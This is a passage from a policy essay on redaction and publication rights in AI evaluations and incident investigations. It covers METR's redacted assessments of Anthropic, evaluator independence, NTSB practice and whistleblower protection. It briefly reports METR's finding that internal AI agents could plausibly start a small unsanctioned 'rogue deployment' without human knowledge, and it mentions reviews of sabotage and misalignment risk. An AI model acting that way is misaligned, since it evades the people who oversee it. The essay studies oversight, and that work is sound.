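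## Deciding who may redact and publish

Few AI investigations have had a neutral party check the redactions. The company under investigation has usually decided what to remove from the report, which gives it more influence than it may appear to have.

A company that checks a report for confidential facts can remove a customer's name, an attack method or the size of an unreleased model. Most people would accept that power, but would object if the company could also change the investigators' account of what happened or stop them from publishing it. The two powers are hard to separate when a confidential fact is also evidence for the report's conclusions.

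Suppose investigators find that a chatbot gave dangerous advice because the company had made its safety filter less sensitive to save money. The filter's settings are a legitimate secret, since attackers could use them to evade it, and the amount saved is commercially sensitive. If the company redacts both, the investigators can still write that it weakened the filter to cut costs, but they can't show the evidence, and readers can't tell who is right if the company disputes the finding. The investigators may foresee that dispute and write only that the filter did not respond, in which case the redactions will have changed the report's conclusion.

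### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

The best-documented example is a risk assessment, not an incident investigation. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It faced the same problem as incident investigators because the facts that best supported its findings were also commercial secrets.

METR published the assessment on 5 November 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

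The main public evidence is a score that combines results from many benchmarks. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Someone with only these figures could reasonably believe the acceleration was slight or dramatic.

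METR had seen much more than this, including internal data on training, computing and forecasts for a future model. Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

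METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the various bottlenecks, so readers have to take one of the assessment's most important findings largely on trust.

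Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is partly a safety argument, because if AI is speeding up research dangerously, publicly explaining how Anthropic achieved that speedup could make the danger worse. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell which of these purposes motivated any particular redaction.

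Liam Byrne's House of Commons committee asked Anthropic on 27 November for the full METR report or an explanation of each redaction, as Faisal reported in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (2026). Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote to Byrne that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne replied that this reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

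The redactions prevent readers from checking METR's arithmetic and from interpreting the hidden evidence themselves. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Other experts might have read it differently. Mowshowitz thinks METR was hinting that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence does. That may be right, but readers have little reason to be confident in evidence they can't see when the people who have seen it are divided.

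Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had made a more general argument in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A financial auditor can give a short opinion because other accountants know which rules the auditor applied. An AI evaluator has few such rules, so readers need to see more of the reasoning. Incident investigators have less difficulty establishing what happened, because they can check whether a log contains a command, but they have the same difficulty as evaluators when they explain why a model acted as it did.

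Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much an omission can matter even when every published statement is true. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

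METR could point this out because it had read the private version and Anthropic let it publish the comparison. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing METR to publish a finding that a company would not be eager to publicise.

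### What companies want to control

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence" a few days later. But both companies privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

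Those people said the companies were afraid that evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to competitors. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A third person, who knew about past dealings with the companies, told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can include what a company considers crucial intellectual property, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.

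The fear that an evaluator will help a competitor is reasonable, since few people have the skills for this work and several companies want to hire them. But controlling publication does little to prevent it, because an evaluator who wanted to help a competitor would do so in conversation or by changing jobs, not in a public report. Confidentiality agreements and limits on later employment address the problem directly. A ban on working at two companies at once might also help, but it would reduce the number of evaluators available in an already small field and stop one person from noticing a fault that two companies share. Separate teams within one organisation would be a better compromise.

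METR freely published its conclusions from the November assessment, which is consistent with Amodei's promise if "key findings" means conclusions. If the phrase also includes the evidence that makes a finding believable, the promise was only partly kept. The parties to an incident investigation should specify in their agreement which meaning they intend.

METR had already tried to limit companies' control in a pilot project with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examined whether AI agents used inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it very hard to shut down.

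The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chain of thought, and answered questions about how they used and monitored those models. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. METR wrote the public report from what remained after those decisions. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes after they commented, but they had no right to approve the report.

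Requiring a company to decide what must stay secret before it sees the public argument is a good way to separate facts from conclusions. The company can't easily remove a fact just because it dislikes the sentence it appears in. But it has the private report, so it can probably guess which facts will be embarrassing.

A more serious weakness of the pilot was that each company could leave without any public announcement at any point before it approved the use of its information. Suppose the evaluators in a similar project found a dangerous fault at two of six companies. If those two left, the public report would cover only the four companies with no such fault, and readers would not know that any were missing. METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. These terms would not work for an incident investigation, because it usually concerns one company,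 and there would be no report if that company left.

METR also acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but an evaluator that needs the companies to invite it back may judge more claims to be weak than a regulator would.

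### Reading a redaction statement

Redaction statements differ in how much detail they give. After METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, a reader asked whether redactions had affected its conclusions. Sato, who works at METR, answered that they had not and listed what was missing: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. The answer is short, but it shows roughly what kind of information was left out.

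A statement that the company removed nothing is less informative when the evaluators saw few of its secrets, because there was less to remove. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In the November assessment of its research, Anthropic had a narrower right to redact but removed most of the best evidence. The difference probably has a lot to do with access. The October reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, while the November team had seen extensive data on how the company trains its models.

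Evidence can also stay hidden without anyone redacting it. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR said Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. But the risk report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, and Anthropic had published only summaries of their results. METR did not review whether leaving out the rest was appropriate.

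The opposite approach is to have an outsider judge the redactions. When Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and covered the redactions in its review. This gave readers an outside opinion on passages they could not see.

Edits are harder to detect than deletions. METR drafted a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR signed off. METR (2026) disclosed this at the top of the summary, but readers cannot tell whether any edits changed the meaning, for example by replacing "likely" with "possible". Investigators who accept such terms should keep both the original draft and the edited version so that a regulator or court could compare them.

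A more useful redaction statement would give the number of redactions, the subject of each one, the reason for it and the conclusion it affects. Investigators could also state their confidence in each main conclusion twice, once based on everything they saw and once based only on what they published. If the two differ widely, readers know they are relying on the investigators' judgement. Investigators might have to leave some entries vague, as METR found, because even the subject of a redaction can reveal a secret.

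A statement from the investigators cannot cover evidence they never saw, and it depends on their opinion of what was important. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A reader who disagrees with that opinion has no way to challenge it.

### Lessons from air accidents

Air-accident investigators also need help from companies that may be at fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, can invite the airline and the aircraft's manufacturer to take part as "parties", because their engineers understand the aircraft better than almost anyone else. These engineers help examine wreckage and interpret flight data. The companies may not send lawyers or insurers to represent them, and they take no part in the NTSB's analysis or its decision on probable cause.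 If they disagree, they can submit their own proposed findings for the public record.

A party to an NTSB investigation needs the agency's permission to release information from it. After Boeing gave reporters unpublished details in June 2024 about a panel that had blown out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft, the NTSB cut off the company's access to information the investigation was producing. In METR's November assessment, by contrast, the company being assessed decided what the investigators could release.

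The NTSB also has to protect very private evidence. Federal law forbids it to release cockpit voice recordings, which may contain a pilot's last words. But it must publish the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant to the accident. Importantly, the NTSB decides what is relevant, not the airline. It usually publishes these parts when it holds a public hearing or puts most of its factual reports in the public docket, a file of evidence that also includes interviews, photographs and test results. The docket often opens before the NTSB has announced a cause, so other experts can form their own view. Investigators could treat a chatbot conversation or an agent's chain of thought similarly, keeping the full record private and publishing the relevant passages.

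The NTSB can publish a trade secret if necessary to protect health and safety, but it must first give the owner notice and a chance to object, unless the delay would itself be harmful. Under the international rules for air accidents, the investigating country sends its draft report to the other countries involved, including the one where the manufacturer is based, and normally gives them 60 days to comment. It then either changes the report or, if the commenting country wishes, attaches the comments.

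An AI company could agree to some of these rules by contract, but others need a law.

| Air-accident rule | Could a contract copy it? | What a law would add |
|---|---|---|
| Company engineers help establish facts but do not decide the cause | Yes | The company could not end the investigation by withdrawing |
| The investigator chooses the relevant parts of a private recording | Yes, if the company agrees and users' privacy rights allow it | A clear right to publish over an objection |
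| A public docket contains the evidence | Partly, since the company could exclude records | Power to obtain the records and decide which to include |
| The agency may publish a trade secret to protect safety | Only if the company signs away its veto in advance | A power that applies to every company |
| Investigators can demand records and testimony | No, beyond suing for breach of contract | Subpoenas that a court will enforce |
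| Courts cannot use the agency's final report in a damages claim | No, because a contract does not bind victims | Less reason for the company's lawyers to resist candour |

The comparison has limits. The NTSB investigates to prevent accidents and leaves blame to the courts, while AI incident investigators may also try to determine who was responsible. A company has more to lose from a report that assigns responsibility, especially if victims can use it in a lawsuit. Technical secrets may also be harder to protect, because a single sentence might reveal a useful training method, whereas an investigator can explain why an engine failed without teaching a competitor to build one.

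### Settling disputes over redactions

Companies and investigators can agree on several protections without waiting for a law.

The agreement should list the allowed grounds for redaction. It could allow redacting a passage that would identify a private person, reveal a specific technical secret or give usable help to an attacker. It should not allow redaction to avoid embarrassment or a lawsuit, or merely because information is non-public. The November assessment accepted that last ground, but almost everything an investigator learns inside a company is non-public, so it would permit almost any redaction.

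The agreement should also give the company a deadline, such as ten working days, to object to specific passages. After that, the investigators could publish the rest, but they would still have to remove a user's name or a working attack if somebody noticed one after the deadline. A deadline is especially important after an incident because other companies' systems may have the same fault.

If the parties still disagree, a neutral referee could decide. This could be a retired judge with a technical adviser, provided the company was not the only party choosing them. The referee could use a method from American baseball, where each side in some salary disputes makes an offer and the arbitrator has to choose one unchanged. Here each side would propose wording for the disputed passage. An unreasonable proposal would probably lose, so both sides would have a reason to be moderate. The method would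 work badly where even the mildest wording reveals the secret. The referee would then have to choose between publishing the passage and moving it to a confidential annex.

A regulator should receive an unredacted copy. The public still could not check the findings, but the regulator could act on the evidence and return to the company without an invitation. Mowshowitz accepts the November redactions as a condition of getting the report, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Congress has that power, but a company might reasonably worry about leaks, since the Constitution protects members who reveal secrets in official proceedings. A specialist agency with a legal duty of confidentiality would be a safer recipient.

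Finally, each redaction should have an expiry date, except those that protect users' private details. A fact about a training run may be valuable for a year but of little interest after three. The company could get an extension from the referee only if it showed that the information was still dangerous or commercially useful. Later release cannot help people make decisions today, but it would let outsiders check whether the redactions had been fair. A company that expected this would probably redact more carefully.

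Stricter terms could make companies less willing to let investigators in, which matters while access depends on their consent. This is probably why METR accepted the terms it did. But a list of allowed grounds for redaction and a deadline would place very little burden on an honest company. If a company refused even those, its refusal would be useful evidence of how it planned to use its redaction rights.

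### Employees who talk to investigators

Employees often tell investigators which records to request, and they may risk their jobs by doing so. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who, it said, had broken its rules for handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal story that OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

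Serious arguments support OpenAI's position. A company cannot protect its secrets if each employee can decide which outsiders to share them with, even when the recipients are trustworthy. METR's security incidents show that thieves target evaluators. If informal sharing became common, companies might also give evaluators less access through official channels.

But dismissals can also silence people who have done nothing wrong, because other employees may conclude that even permitted contact with an evaluator is dangerous. Rules on sensitive information can also cover evidence of the company's own failures, so enforcing them strictly may hide those failures, even if the company doesn't intend it. An outsider can't judge the dismissals fairly from the accusation alone, without knowing what the researchers shared, whether it concerned a danger to the public and whether they had a safe official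 way to report it.

The law gives such employees limited help. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone with suitable authority inside the company. It does not cover reports to private evaluators, so an employee who took the same document to a nonprofit would have to rely on other laws or the company's goodwill.

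An investigation agreement can fill part of this gap if its promise not to retaliate also covers employees who contact the investigators on their own initiative through a secure channel. The company could still punish someone who sent the same file to a journalist or a competitor. Staff should be able to use the channel without the company finding out, which they could not do under Apollo's terms at OpenAI.

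Aviation has a useful model for people who are afraid to come forward. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it has learned. Their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. An AI version would need a neutral host and probably a law to protect people who report. It would also have to handle model secrets, because a report that named no one could still describe a training method known to only five people, and the company could then narrow its search for the author to those five.
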